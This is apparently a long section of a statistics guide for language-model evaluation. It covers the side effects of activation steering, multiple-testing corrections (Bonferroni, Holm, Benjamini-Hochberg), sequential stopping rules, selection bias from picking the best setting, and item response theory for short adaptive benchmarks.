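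*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the side effects of 23 steering methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Its test suite, SteerScope, covers 500 concepts. To measure control, a judge model scores from 0 to 2 how clearly an answer expresses the concept. Another 11 metrics track side effects on language quality, capabilities and safety. Most methods with adjustable strength ran at 14 settings, so a reader can compare their side effects at the same level of control.

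Every activation steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than an ordinary written prompt also caused larger average side effects. For example, A-PSR, a method that learns how strongly to steer each token, raised the concept score of the larger model by 1.30 points but worsened the 11 metrics by an average of 12% of their ranges. Yang and colleagues reweighted the metrics at random a million times. On the larger model, the prompt remained unbeaten in 99.9% of the weightings, or 92% when the weight was concentrated on a few metrics. This check treats every score as exact, so it can't show whether sampling error might change the ranking.

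Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, provide similar evidence about steering strength. They normally discard any vector that changes the model's next-word predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering often changed the target behavior more, but the side effects often more than doubled.

### Which reported side effects exceed their sampling error

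For each method and strength, SteerScope tests capability with 20 MMLU questions for each of 500 concepts, or 10,000 in total. It uses only 50 concepts for MATH, a set of math problems, and IFEval, a test of following instructions, again with 20 questions per concept, or 1,000 per test. With the worked example's variance, 10,000 questions would support a margin of 0.7 points and 1,000 a margin of 2.3.

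The real margins are wider. Each concept has its own vector, and some vectors probably do more damage than others, so the 50 concepts behave like the groups in the previous section. The models also answered MATH and IFEval at a temperature of 1, which adds random variation to their answers. SteerScope can measure only average damage across vectors, since 20 questions give an interval of about ±13 points for any single vector.

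Yang and colleagues present these capability results as curves with 95% bands, without a table of values. Readers can see a large loss but can't check a 2-point margin. The bands also leave out variation from retraining the vectors, generating new answers and judging them again.

The paper does tabulate losses in relevance (whether an answer addresses the user's instruction) and fluency, each on a scale from 0 to 2. A control called Random, built from shuffled training labels, gives a rough idea of the noise. These are the losses on 1,000 English prompts:

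| Method | Relevance, 2B model | Relevance, 9B model | Fluency, 2B model | Fluency, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.026 |
| Written prompt | 0.111 | 0.038 | 0.014 | 0.042 |
| A-PSR | 0.484 | 0.198 | 0.068 | 0.104 |
| ReFT-r1, another learned method | 0.319 | 0.910 | 0.206 | 0.218 |

Both steering methods reduce relevance by clearly more than noise, and so does the written prompt on the smaller model. The prompt's other three losses are too close to Random's to judge without intervals.

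Some weak vectors raised MMLU scores, but some of these gains disappeared or became losses when Yang and colleagues reversed the vector. They suggest that the steered concept interacts with the tested ability. But a gain that arose by chance would also tend to disappear in the reversed run, so the reversal is convincing evidence of an interaction only for gains well outside the bands.

Siu and colleagues tested five steering methods on three main models, with 18 datasets covering nine areas of safety and capability. They steered the models to stop refusing harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, and measured what else changed. Their summary measure, entanglement, is the root mean square of the changes in all the areas they did not target.

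The largest effects are far beyond sampling error. Scores for social behaviors, such as avoiding sycophancy, fell by up to 76% on about 110 prompts per behavior. Removing refusals also lowered scores on a 750-question test of commonsense morality by up to 26%. The meaning of the social scores is less certain because a judge model assigned them, and Siu and colleagues advise reading them as indicative trends.

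Smaller entanglement values are harder to interpret because squaring makes every change positive, so random errors add up instead of canceling. With the worked example's accuracy and correlation, sampling error alone would produce an entanglement of about 2.8 points on 110 prompts. The reported values for social behaviors were 12.9 points when the target was refusal, but only 4.2 for hallucination and 3.7 for bias, so the last two could be largely noise.

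The same calculation matters for the claim that reasoning is "robust". The two main reasoning tests have 448 and 500 questions, so sampling error alone would produce a value of about 1.3 points. The reported values were 0.8 to 1.1. This is good evidence against large average losses, but a single comparison of this size can't establish that the loss is under 2 points. There may also be a small real loss, because harmful changes made up 85% to 93% of the sum of squared changes for reasoning, while pure noise should give about half. This evidence is limited because every comparison for a given model uses the same unsteered scores. The robustness claim also applies only to vectors that passed the filter, which removes many of the vectors most likely to do damage.

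A separate test of reasoning over long documents had only 180 questions. Siu and colleagues describe its side effects as minimal, with changes of at most 6.1 points, and give no intervals. A 6.1-point drop is a net loss of 11 correct answers. If steering made 11 answers wrong and none right, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.001. If it made 20 wrong and 9 right, the p-value is 0.06. The paper doesn't report this split, and the drop is one of the two largest changes in 110 comparisons, so its significance is impossible to judge. (Ong and colleagues' matrix of 67 behaviors has the same problem of many comparisons on a larger scale.)

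The long-document test has a more basic flaw, because two of the four models scored 26.1% on it without steering, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Their scores had almost no room to fall, so a stable score provides little evidence of whether steering damages long-document reasoning.

### Reporting what a null result could have detected

Chun and Elkins show how to report a null result well in *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026). They tested whether emotional appeals sway language models that must apply fixed rules, such as those for deciding on a loan. Eight models judged nine scenarios, each with an emotional story or a neutral text of similar length.

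They state that 20 answers per condition can detect only shifts of 44 points or more, so a null result from a sample that small is weak evidence of no change. They then pool 14,618 answers and find an average shift of −0.1 points, with a 95% interval of −1.7 to +1.4. That width implies a minimum detectable effect of about 2.2 points. The interval also lies within their margin of 3 points, which they justify with outside standards, such as the 4- to 5-point differences in approval rates that US regulators treat as a sign of unequal lending.

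The study also has a positive control, a change that should affect the result if the test works. When Chun and Elkins altered a decisive fact, such as raising an applicant's credit score above the required minimum, the models responded correctly 82% of the time. In two academic scenarios they did so only 44% and 55% of the time, so the null result is less informative there.

They interpret the results for individual models less carefully. An effect can be called practically zero only if its whole interval lies within the 3-point margin, but one chart caption treats overlap with the margin as enough. The interval for Mistral-7B, from −4.5 to −0.5, overlaps the margin but extends beyond it. The text does name Mistral-7B as an exception and suggests that missing answers may explain its result. Nine scenarios are also a small sample from which to generalize to other decisions, however many answers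 each one has.

A steering paper can do this in a few lines by stating the margin and the number of questions, giving the interval for the change in accuracy at the strength used for the control outcome, and adding a positive control. The simplest positive control is the same vector at a strength known to break the model. If the capability score doesn't fall at that strength, the benchmark can't detect the damage it is meant to rule out.

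## Testing many behaviors, strengths and methods at once

The calculations so far use a 5% error rate for a single comparison. A steering study usually makes many comparisons because it tries several layers and strengths on several behaviors, and each one adds another chance of a false positive.

### How false positives multiply

Suppose a team compares methods A and B at five layers and four strengths, which makes 20 comparisons. Even if the methods produce equal sycophancy at every setting, the team should expect one significant difference. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the general rule that, without any real effects, $m$ tests at a 5% error rate produce $0.05m$ false positives on average, or three in 60 tests. If the 20 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

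Tests that share prompts are not independent. A set of prompts that happens to favor B will favor it at most settings, so false positives tend to cluster. This makes the chance of at least one false positive lower than 64%, but the average number is still one.

The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of methods being ranked. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* gives the number of pairs among $K$ models as $K(K-1)/2$, so ten steering methods need 45 comparisons for one behavior and 900 for 20 behaviors.

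### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni and Holm procedures limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive among all the tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false positives among the significant results.

Suppose a team tests five behaviors and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.011, 0.032, 0.035 and 0.30.

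Bonferroni divides the error rate by the number of tests. The threshold is $0.05/5 = 0.01$, and only the smallest p-value passes.

Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with $0.05/5$, the next with $0.05/4$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here 0.001 is below 0.01 and 0.011 is below 0.0125, but 0.032 is above 0.0167, so two results are significant. Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never yields fewer significant results. Bonferroni's main advantage is that it makes sample sizes easier to plan.

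Benjamini-Hochberg compares the $i$-th smallest p-value with $0.05 \times i/m$, finds the largest $i$ that passes, and counts that result and all smaller p-values as significant. The thresholds here are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The fourth p-value passes, so four results are significant, including the 0.032 that missed its own threshold. Papers often report adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) gives the formula:

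$$q_{(i)} = \min_{j \ge i} \frac{p_{(j)} \cdot m}{j}$$

In the example, the adjusted values are 0.005, 0.028, 0.044, 0.044 and 0.30.

Holm suits a paper that will make a separate claim from each significant result. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a survey of side effects, where a few false entries in a long list do little harm. Its 5% limit applies to the average share of false results over hypothetical repetitions of the study, so any particular list may contain a larger share.

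A claim that requires every test to succeed needs no correction for multiple testing. If a team wants to show that steering damages none of five abilities, a single failed non-inferiority test blocks the claim. However, requiring every test to succeed reduces power. Five independent tests with 80% power each will all succeed only 33% of the time.

### What a correction costs in items

With 20 comparisons, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0025, and the multiplier 1.96 in the sample-size formula becomes 3.023:

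$$n = (3.023 + 0.842)^2 \times \frac{0.341}{0.05^2} \approx 2{,}040$$

| Comparisons | Chance of a false positive without correction, independent tests | Bonferroni threshold | Prompts per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 1,070 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.01 | 1,590 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.0025 | 2,040 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.0005 | 2,550 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.00005 | 3,270 |

Going from one comparison to 20 nearly doubles the number of prompts needed, but going from 20 to 1,000 adds only another 60%. A team that corrects for 20 comparisons but keeps the 1,070 prompts needed for one has 41% power for each comparison.

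Evaluators can test twenty settings for sycophancy on the same 2,040 prompts, though the models have to answer them again at each setting. Testing twenty behaviors requires a separate set of prompts for each, or about 40,800 in total. They can use fewer prompts if they name one main comparison in advance, test it at the full 5% significance level, and treat the others as exploratory.

### Choosing the best setting on the test items

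Researchers often try several strengths or layers and report the best one. If they choose it using the same prompts they use to compute the reported score, that score will be too high, because the chosen setting did best partly by chance.

Suppose method B has ten equally good settings, and each measured rate has a standard error of 5 points, as with about 100 prompts. The largest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the center, so the highest-scoring setting appears on average about 7.7 points better than it is. If the team runs method A only at its published default, this bias favors B by more than the 5-point gap in the worked example. Correcting the p-values doesn't remove the bias from the reported effect.

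Testing every setting on the same prompts reduces the bias, because an easy set of prompts raises every setting's score and doesn't affect which one scores highest. If the errors of any two settings have a correlation of $r$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. At a correlation of 0.8, it is about 3.4 points.

A separate selection set removes the bias. The team chooses the setting on, say, 100 prompts and then tests only that setting on 1,070 new ones. With a small selection set, the team may choose a slightly worse setting, but the final score will be an unbiased estimate for that setting. A fair comparison also requires trying the same number of settings for both methods.

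Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured this bias for prompts. They used two automated search methods to find better prompts for 11 models on the math and law questions of MMLU-Pro. When they chose the best prompt from a shortlist and reported its score on the same questions used to choose it, the scores averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference, depending on the subject and search method.

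Those figures probably overstate the selection bias. The reference is the expected score of a rule that picks a prompt at random, with weights that barely depend on accuracy. A prompt with 40% accuracy gets a weight only about 10% larger than one with 30%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average score, and part of the gap may exist because the best prompt is better than average. Another of their methods gives a cleaner estimate by repeatedly picking the best prompt on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half. The resulting scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when the same questions were used for both picking and scoring. This drop is still at least as large as the 0.7-point difference that Kelkar and colleagues measured between two steering vectors.

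### A matrix of 67 behaviors

Ong and colleagues made thousands of comparisons per model. They steered three models (Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B) toward each of 67 behaviors and had the judge score every answer on all 67. For each steered behavior, the model answered 96 prompts, 16 from each of six types, such as coding requests and messages from upset users. It answered each prompt four times at each of five strengths, which gives 67 × 96 × 20, or about 128,000, answers per model.

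For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores as a function of steering strength. Each entry in their matrix is the average of the 96 slopes for one steered behavior and one measured behavior, and they used a t-test to check whether that average differs from zero. Using one slope per prompt avoids the mistake of treating the 20 answers to a prompt as independent items.

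Ong and colleagues kept only the steered behaviors that the vectors reliably changed, which left 52, 52 and 47 for the three models, and tested the effect of each on the 66 other behaviors. This made 3,432 tests for each Gemma model and 3,102 for Qwen. If there were no real effects, an uncorrected 5% threshold would still have produced about 170 significant results per Gemma model. To correct for this, they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure across all of each model's tests. After correction, 1,124, 1,676 and 1,562 results were significant, or 33% to 50% of each model's tests. At a false discovery rate of 5%, no more than about 55 to 85 of these per model should be false positives on average.

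The correction reduced power only slightly because so many of the entries were significant. For the smallest model, the p-value cutoff was about 0.016, while Bonferroni would have set it at 0.000015. Bonferroni would have raised the smallest detectable shift from 0.10 to about 0.16 on the four-point scale.

The false discovery rate is less certain because the tests are not independent. The same answers produce all the scores in a row, and one pattern, longer versus terser answers, accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. The proof behind Benjamini-Hochberg covers only independent tests and some forms of positive dependence, though the procedure usually still controls the rate well in cases like this. The t-test also treats the 96 prompts as independent, although they come in six groups, so the p-values are more reliable for these six types of prompt than for prompts in general.

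The results were quite reproducible. When Ong and colleagues rebuilt the matrix from two separate halves of the prompts, the rank correlations between the two versions were 0.73, 0.84 and 0.86 for the three models. For the 100 largest effects in each half, the direction agreed at least 99% of the time. Surprisingly, in 18% to 26% of the pairs of behaviors that significantly affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs. On Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In 95% to 100% of such pairs, both signs were the same in both halves of the prompts.

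But the same judge scored both halves, so any systematic errors it made would also be reproducible. A second judge from another model family largely agreed with it, but it agreed much less with a person. One of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviors, and the judge's scores reached the planned correlation of 0.70 with those ratings on only four behaviors. The matrix is therefore strong evidence that steering changes many of the judge's scores at once, but weaker evidence about the behaviors those scores are meant to measure.

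### When a model proposes the behaviors

Ong and colleagues fixed their list in advance. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a language model searches another model's outputs for patterns, such as a tendency to draw orange cats. They tried five search methods that report a pattern whenever the searching model judges the evidence convincing. After retesting each reported pattern with 100 new queries, they estimated false discovery rates between 40% and nearly 100%.

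They then spent half of the queries on finding candidates and the other half on testing them with e-values. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when there is no effect, so large values count against chance. The e-value version of Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the $k$ hypotheses with the largest e-values, where $k$ is the largest number for which

$$k \times E_{[k]} \ge m/\alpha$$

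Here $E_{[k]}$ is the $k$-th largest e-value and $\alpha$ is the target rate. The guarantee holds under any dependence between the tests. With a 10% target, the procedure brought the false discovery rate close to 10%, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns with the same number of queries, presumably in part because half of the queries were used for testing. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, recovers some power by adjusting the threshold to the number of hypotheses it actually tested.

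Most of the false patterns seem to have come from not testing the patterns at all, and fewer from not correcting for the number of tests. Testing each pattern without that correction worked reasonably well in the experiments with real models, but it exceeded the target rate in simulations where real patterns were rare.

### Why stopping at significance inflates error

Checking results as they come in and stopping once the gap is significant also raises the risk of a false positive, because each check is another chance to get one. If the methods are equally good, a team that checks after each fifth of the prompts will find a significant difference at some point about 14% of the time. With ten equally spaced checks, this rises to about 19%.

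Group sequential tests solve this by fixing the number of checks in advance and using a stricter threshold at each. Pocock's version uses the same threshold every time, while O'Brien and Fleming's starts very strict and ends near 0.05:

| Share of prompts tested | Pocock threshold | O'Brien-Fleming threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 40% | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 60% | 0.016 | 0.008 |
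| 80% | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 100% | 0.016 | 0.041 |

In the worked example, a Pocock test with five checks needs up to about 1,315 prompts for 80% power, compared with 1,070 for a single test. But if the true gap is 5 points, it often stops early and uses roughly 850 prompts on average. If there is no gap, it usually runs to the end and uses more prompts than the single test. The O'Brien-Fleming version needs at most about 1,100 prompts but is less likely to stop very early.

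E-values let researchers check their results as often as they like. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) likens an e-value to the winnings of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis of no effect in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. A researcher who multiplies the e-values from successive batches can therefore stop and reject the hypothesis at the 5% level whenever the product reaches 20.

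### Measured savings

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to 1,000 pairs of models that answer questions about images, on a 14,400-question benchmark. When two models differed by more than 2 points, stopping early usually made at least 60% of the questions unnecessary. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the full benchmark, and about 24% of all pairs remained unresolved.

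These savings are relative to a benchmark far larger than most comparisons need. A team that has already planned for 1,070 prompts would probably save closer to the 20% in the worked example. Arviv and colleagues also report that their method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions, but their method could use up to 12 times as many questions. They did not correct for the number of pairs.

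In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) combined early stopping with a Bonferroni correction. They looked for factors that influence a model's decisions on job, loan and university applications but that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning. One language model proposed the factors, such as gender or formal writing, and another wrote two versions of each application that differed in only one factor. They compared the decisions on the two versions using McNemar's test. There were typically 30 to 190 factors per model, so the Bonferroni threshold for significance was between 0.0003 and 0.0016.

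Testing began with 200 applications per factor and expanded in four to six stages. It stopped early for a factor if the difference passed an O'Brien-Fleming threshold, if the factor's simulated chance of becoming significant was below 1%, or if the model cited the factor in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed. Stopping early reduced the number of application pairs by about 40% and the total cost from roughly $7,500 to $5,000. Across seven models, the search found 52 biases, with an average effect of 3.4 points.

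The error control is slightly looser than intended. Arcuschin and colleagues compare each stage's p-value with a formula for the total error allowed up to that stage, and the last stage still uses the full Bonferroni threshold. With four equally spaced checks, this would raise a 5% error rate to about 6%. Effects from tests that stopped early are probably also somewhat overstated, since a test is more likely to stop early when chance inflates the measured effect.

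Of the 52 biases, 17 have 95% intervals that include zero, even though they passed a much stricter test. The intervals are probably too wide, because the Agresti-Caffo method is designed for separate groups and ignores the pairing. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for minority applicants 6 percentage points more often, with a p-value of about $3 \times 10^{-13}$. The reported interval runs from 2.7 to 9.3 points, but one that matches the p-value would run from about 4.4 to 7.6.

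### Bayesian stopping rules

A Bayesian analysis combines a prior distribution with the data, and the resulting posterior distribution does not depend on the rule used to stop collecting data. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses this principle to justify stopping a test once the estimate is precise enough, whether or not the result is significant. The default target is a 97% credible interval (a range that contains the true value with 97% posterior probability) less than 5 points wide. A fallback rule stops the test when the interval has nearly stopped shrinking.

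Pilditch tried the method on nine evaluations, most with 200 items and ten answers per item. It would have removed 57% to 97% of the answers, 81% on average, and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 points. For yes/no scores, it would have removed 59% to 84% of the answers. At least one of these tests cannot have reached the target precision. An interval 5 points wide around a rate of 50% requires about 1,900 independent answers, but the yes/no test with a score near 50% stopped after at most about 810, probably because of the fallback rule.

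The principle also doesn't guarantee that the intervals contain the true value as often as they should. In Pilditch's simulations, intervals with a nominal 94% probability contained it only about 80% of the time. Repeated checking can also affect Bayesian tests. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes that Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, are immune to the stopping rule only under specific conditions. A team that uses a Bayesian rule to decide which steering method is better should therefore simulate the whole procedure with two equally good methods and count how often it rates one as better.

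## Choosing test items with item response theory

Some test questions separate strong models from weak ones much better than others, but the sample-size formulas so far treat all questions as interchangeable. Item response theory (IRT), which schools and universities have long used for standardized tests, estimates how well each question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. Several research groups have used it to shrink benchmarks from thousands of questions to a hundred or fewer.

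### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

IRT assumes that each language model has an ability $\theta$, a number that nobody observes directly but that determines the chance of a correct answer to each question. In the one-parameter logistic model, questions differ only in their difficulty $b$:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two units above.

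The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $a$, which sets how sharply the chance changes with ability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

With a discrimination of 2, one extra unit of ability raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 88%. With a discrimination of 0.2, the chance rises only to 55%, so weak and strong models do almost equally well on the item. The units of ability are arbitrary, and researchers usually set them so that the language models used for fitting have an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of a correct answer to account for lucky guesses.

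### Item information

In the two-parameter model, one question adds this much information about a model's ability:

$$I = a^2 P(1-P)$$

The information from separate questions adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is

$$SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum I}}$$

A question with discrimination 2 and a difficulty equal to the model's ability has an information value of $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.0$. A question with discrimination 1 and a difficulty two units above the model's ability has a value of $0.119 \times 0.881$, or about 0.105, so it takes nearly ten questions of the second kind to provide as much information as one of the first.

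| Discrimination | Difficulty relative to ability | Chance of a correct answer | Information | Questions for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | equal | 50% | 1.0 | 25 |
| 1 | equal | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 units too hard | 12% | 0.105 | 238 |
| 2 | 2 units too hard | 2% | 0.071 | 354 |

High discrimination helps only near the right difficulty. In the last row, the model fails almost every time, and another failure adds very little.

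Informative questions help because they turn the same difference in ability into a larger difference in scores, not because they make individual answers less noisy. Suppose two models differ by 0.4 units of ability and answer questions whose difficulty is midway between their abilities. If the questions have a discrimination of 2, the models score about 60% and 40%, and 100 questions are enough to detect the gap with 80% power. If the discrimination is 1, they score about 55% and 45%, and detecting the gap with the same power takes 400 questions.

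### Building a calibrated item bank

Choosing items with item response theory requires knowing each question's difficulty and discrimination. Calibration is the step that estimates both from many models' answers to the same questions. Most of the data comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of how thousands of open-weight models answered the questions in six benchmarks.

For their system, ATLAS, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026, *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*) first discarded questions that more than 95% of models got right and those on which success had almost no correlation with the total score. They then fitted the three-parameter model. This is like fitting a logistic regression, except that the explanatory variable, ability, is also unknown and must be estimated from the same answers.

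The next step is to check whether the fitted curves match the data. A common measure of misfit is the RMSEA, for which values below 0.05 are considered good and values up to 0.08 acceptable. ATLAS's values were between 0.04 and 0.07 on its five benchmarks. Li and colleagues also tested local independence, the assumption that answers to two questions are unrelated once ability is accounted for. Ten questions about the same passage would probably violate this assumption, and the standard error formula would then count much of the same information ten times. At most about 2% of question pairs showed noticeable dependence.

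With a calibrated bank, researchers can either choose a fixed short test for all models or let each model's answers determine its next question.

### Fixed short tests

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) had results for 395 models and used three quarters of the models for calibration. They grouped the questions of each benchmark into 100 clusters with similar item parameters, kept the question nearest the center of each cluster, and weighted it by the cluster's size. For MMLU, this reduced about 14,000 questions to 100.

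To estimate the score on the full benchmark of $N$ questions, they combined the model's actual answers $Y_i$ with predictions for the questions it never saw:

$$\widehat{\text{score}} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{\text{asked}} Y_i + \sum_{\text{not asked}} P_i(\hat\theta)\Big)$$

With 100 questions out of 14,000, more than 99% of the terms in this sum are predictions, so any error in the fitted curves directly affects the score. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore averaged this estimate with the weighted score on the 100 questions, giving the real answers more weight when the predictions had been less accurate in earlier tests. The combined estimate differed from the full MMLU score by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 4 for only one of 99 test models.

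The reported 140-fold reduction in questions is relative to running all of MMLU. The reduction relative to a random sample is much smaller. For a model with 70% accuracy, the score on 100 random questions would differ from the full score by about 3.7 points on average. Matching the 2-point error of 100 questions chosen with IRT would take about 330 random questions. Each chosen question therefore replaced roughly three random ones.

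In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) objected that Maia Polo and colleagues had used too few models (395) to fit curves with up to 15 separate abilities. They used more than 5,000 models and a single ability per benchmark. For each of the six benchmarks, they drew 10,000 random subsets, kept a good one with 350 questions, fitted the IRT model to it and removed the least informative questions. This left 858 of the original 28,632 questions. The root-mean-square error was 1.24 points for a single benchmark and 0.58 for the average of all six.

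How much IRT contributed to this precision depends on the benchmark. With 350 questions per benchmark, the best random subset had an error of 1.68 points on HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible continuation of a text. IRT halved that error to about 0.8. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the error fell only from 1.45 to 1.42.

Li and colleagues later tested both published versions of metabench with a different scoring method. The average errors on HellaSwag were 5 and 12 points. The accuracy of a short test apparently depends on using the scoring procedure that came with it.

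### Adaptive tests

A fixed test has to suit both weak and strong models. An adaptive test starts with a question of medium difficulty, updates the estimate of the model's ability after each answer, and picks the question most informative at the new estimate. After a wrong answer, the next question is usually easier.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, calibrated the two-parameter model on 102 models. They used it to follow six other models through training, with 61 to 94 saved checkpoints each. To see whether the results carried over, they used a model's performance on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same capability. The variance measure is the total up-and-down movement of the training curve, relative to its overall rise. With 100 questions per benchmark, the results were:

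| Method | Average error in rank | Movement of the training curve |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, scored by accuracy | 16.9 places | 19.8 |
| Random questions, scored by ability | 10.6 places | 17.8 |
| Adaptive questions, scored by ability | 8.7 places | 6.1 |

Most of the improvement in ranking came from scoring by estimated ability, while adaptive selection made the training curves smoother. The adaptive test's ranking advantage over plain accuracy on random questions shrank as tests got longer. With 500 questions, the average error was 8.3 places for the adaptive test and 9.1 for plain accuracy.

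ATLAS used far more models for calibration, between 3,467 and 4,680 per benchmark. It chose each question at random from the five most informative ones, so that different models didn't all see the same few. A test ended once the model had answered at least 30 questions and the standard error of its ability estimate was below a target. With the strictest target, 0.1, ATLAS needed 41 to 89 questions. On HellaSwag, 41 questions from a bank of 5,600 gave ability estimates that differed by 0.157 on average from those based on the full bank.

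ATLAS's target standard error of 0.1 should give an average error of about 0.08. Its average error was close to or below that on two benchmarks, but on the other three it was 0.15 or more, which is at least about twice what the target implies. The two estimates being compared used slightly different statistical methods, which may explain part of the gap. But the formula for the standard error also assumes that the curves fit perfectly and that the item parameters are known exactly, so a test that stops at 0.1 may be less precise than it appears.

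Converting abilities back into benchmark scores gave these average errors:

| Benchmark | 100 random questions | ATLAS | Questions used by ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 2.4 points | 2.0 points | 41 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 2.1 points | 2.3 points | 48 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 4.9 points | 4.8 points | 70 |
| GSM8K | 2.6 points | 3.9 points | 70 |
| ARC (science questions) | 2.9 points | 3.2 points | 89 |

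The savings on the first two benchmarks are real, but on GSM8K a random test of 70 questions would probably have had an error of about 3.1 points, lower than that of ATLAS.

Li and colleagues measure a test's efficiency by multiplying its error by its number of questions, both relative to a test of 100 random questions. That baseline scores 1, and lower is better. This measure favors any short test. A test of 25 random questions has about twice the error of one with 100, so it scores about 0.5 without using IRT.

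### Scores, rankings and power

None of these four projects measured the power to detect a difference between two models. If each model's estimated score has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$, and the two models' errors are independent, the minimum detectable effect is roughly $2.8 \times \sqrt{2} \times s$.

| Method | Questions per benchmark | What the main result measures | Implied minimum detectable effect |
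|---|---|---|---|
| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | Estimated score | about 10 points |
| metabench | about 143 | Estimated score | about 5 points |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10 to 500 | Ranking and smoothness of training curves | not calculable from the rankings |
| ATLAS, strictest target | 41 to 89 | Ability and estimated score | 10 to 24 points |

These figures apply to the score on the original benchmark, so they don't include the uncertainty from using new questions. They could be too pessimistic for closely related models, whose errors may partly cancel. Still, an average error of 2 points is too large for a test to detect a 5-point gap reliably.

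Stopping rules can create the same false impression. In one demonstration, Hofmann and colleagues ended the test when the standard error fell below the average ability gap between neighboring models on the leaderboard, which took between about 20 and just over 80 questions. But if two neighbors each have a standard error equal to the gap between them, a significance test detects the gap only about 11% of the time. Reaching 80% power takes about 16 times as much information. It takes more than 16 times as many questions, because an adaptive test uses the most informative ones first.

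Adaptive tests also make it harder to compare two models question by question. Two models tested with ATLAS typically share only 11% to 23% of their questions, so McNemar's test can't use most of the answers, and the comparison then depends entirely on the item parameters. With a fixed short test, all the answers can be paired because both models get the same questions.

### Calibrating many questions with few models

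Language model benchmarks often have tens of thousands of questions but only a few hundred models, whereas school tests usually have many pupils and few questions. With so few models, the estimates of the item parameters are imprecise. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, simulated calibrations with 25 to 1,000 models. The uncertainty in difficulty and discrimination fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving it took four times as many models. Asking the same model again reduces answer noise but doesn't increase the number of models.

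Discrimination estimates based on 100 models are very imprecise. For a question of medium difficulty with a true discrimination of 1, the standard error is about 0.26 if the models' abilities are known exactly, so estimates from 0.5 to 1.5 would be unsurprising. Because information depends on the square of discrimination, the question could appear to be anywhere from a quarter as informative as it is to more than twice as informative.

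Selecting the questions with the highest estimated discrimination creates the same problem as reporting the best of many steering strengths. If all 14,000 questions in a bank had a true discrimination of 1, the 100 highest estimates would average about 1.7. Those questions would seem to carry three times their true information, and the test's reported standard error would be far too small. Hofmann and colleagues reduced this problem with a hierarchical prior, which pulls extreme estimates toward the average.

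A hundred fine-tuned versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, so they provide much less information than a hundred unrelated models. Hofmann and colleagues excluded fine-tuned and merged models for this reason, which is partly why they had only 102 models.

### Getting more from each answer

Calibration is more precise when it uses the probability that a model assigns to the correct option, instead of only whether the model's answer was right or wrong. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 models with probability scores to 100 with right/wrong scores reduced the error in the item parameters slightly more than adding 100 models with right/wrong scores. The size of this advantage depends on how noisy the probabilities are, and the simulations used an assumed noise level. Adding a few models with right/wrong scores to 100 with probability scores made the estimates worse,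 because the method gave the noisier right/wrong scores the same weight as the probabilities.

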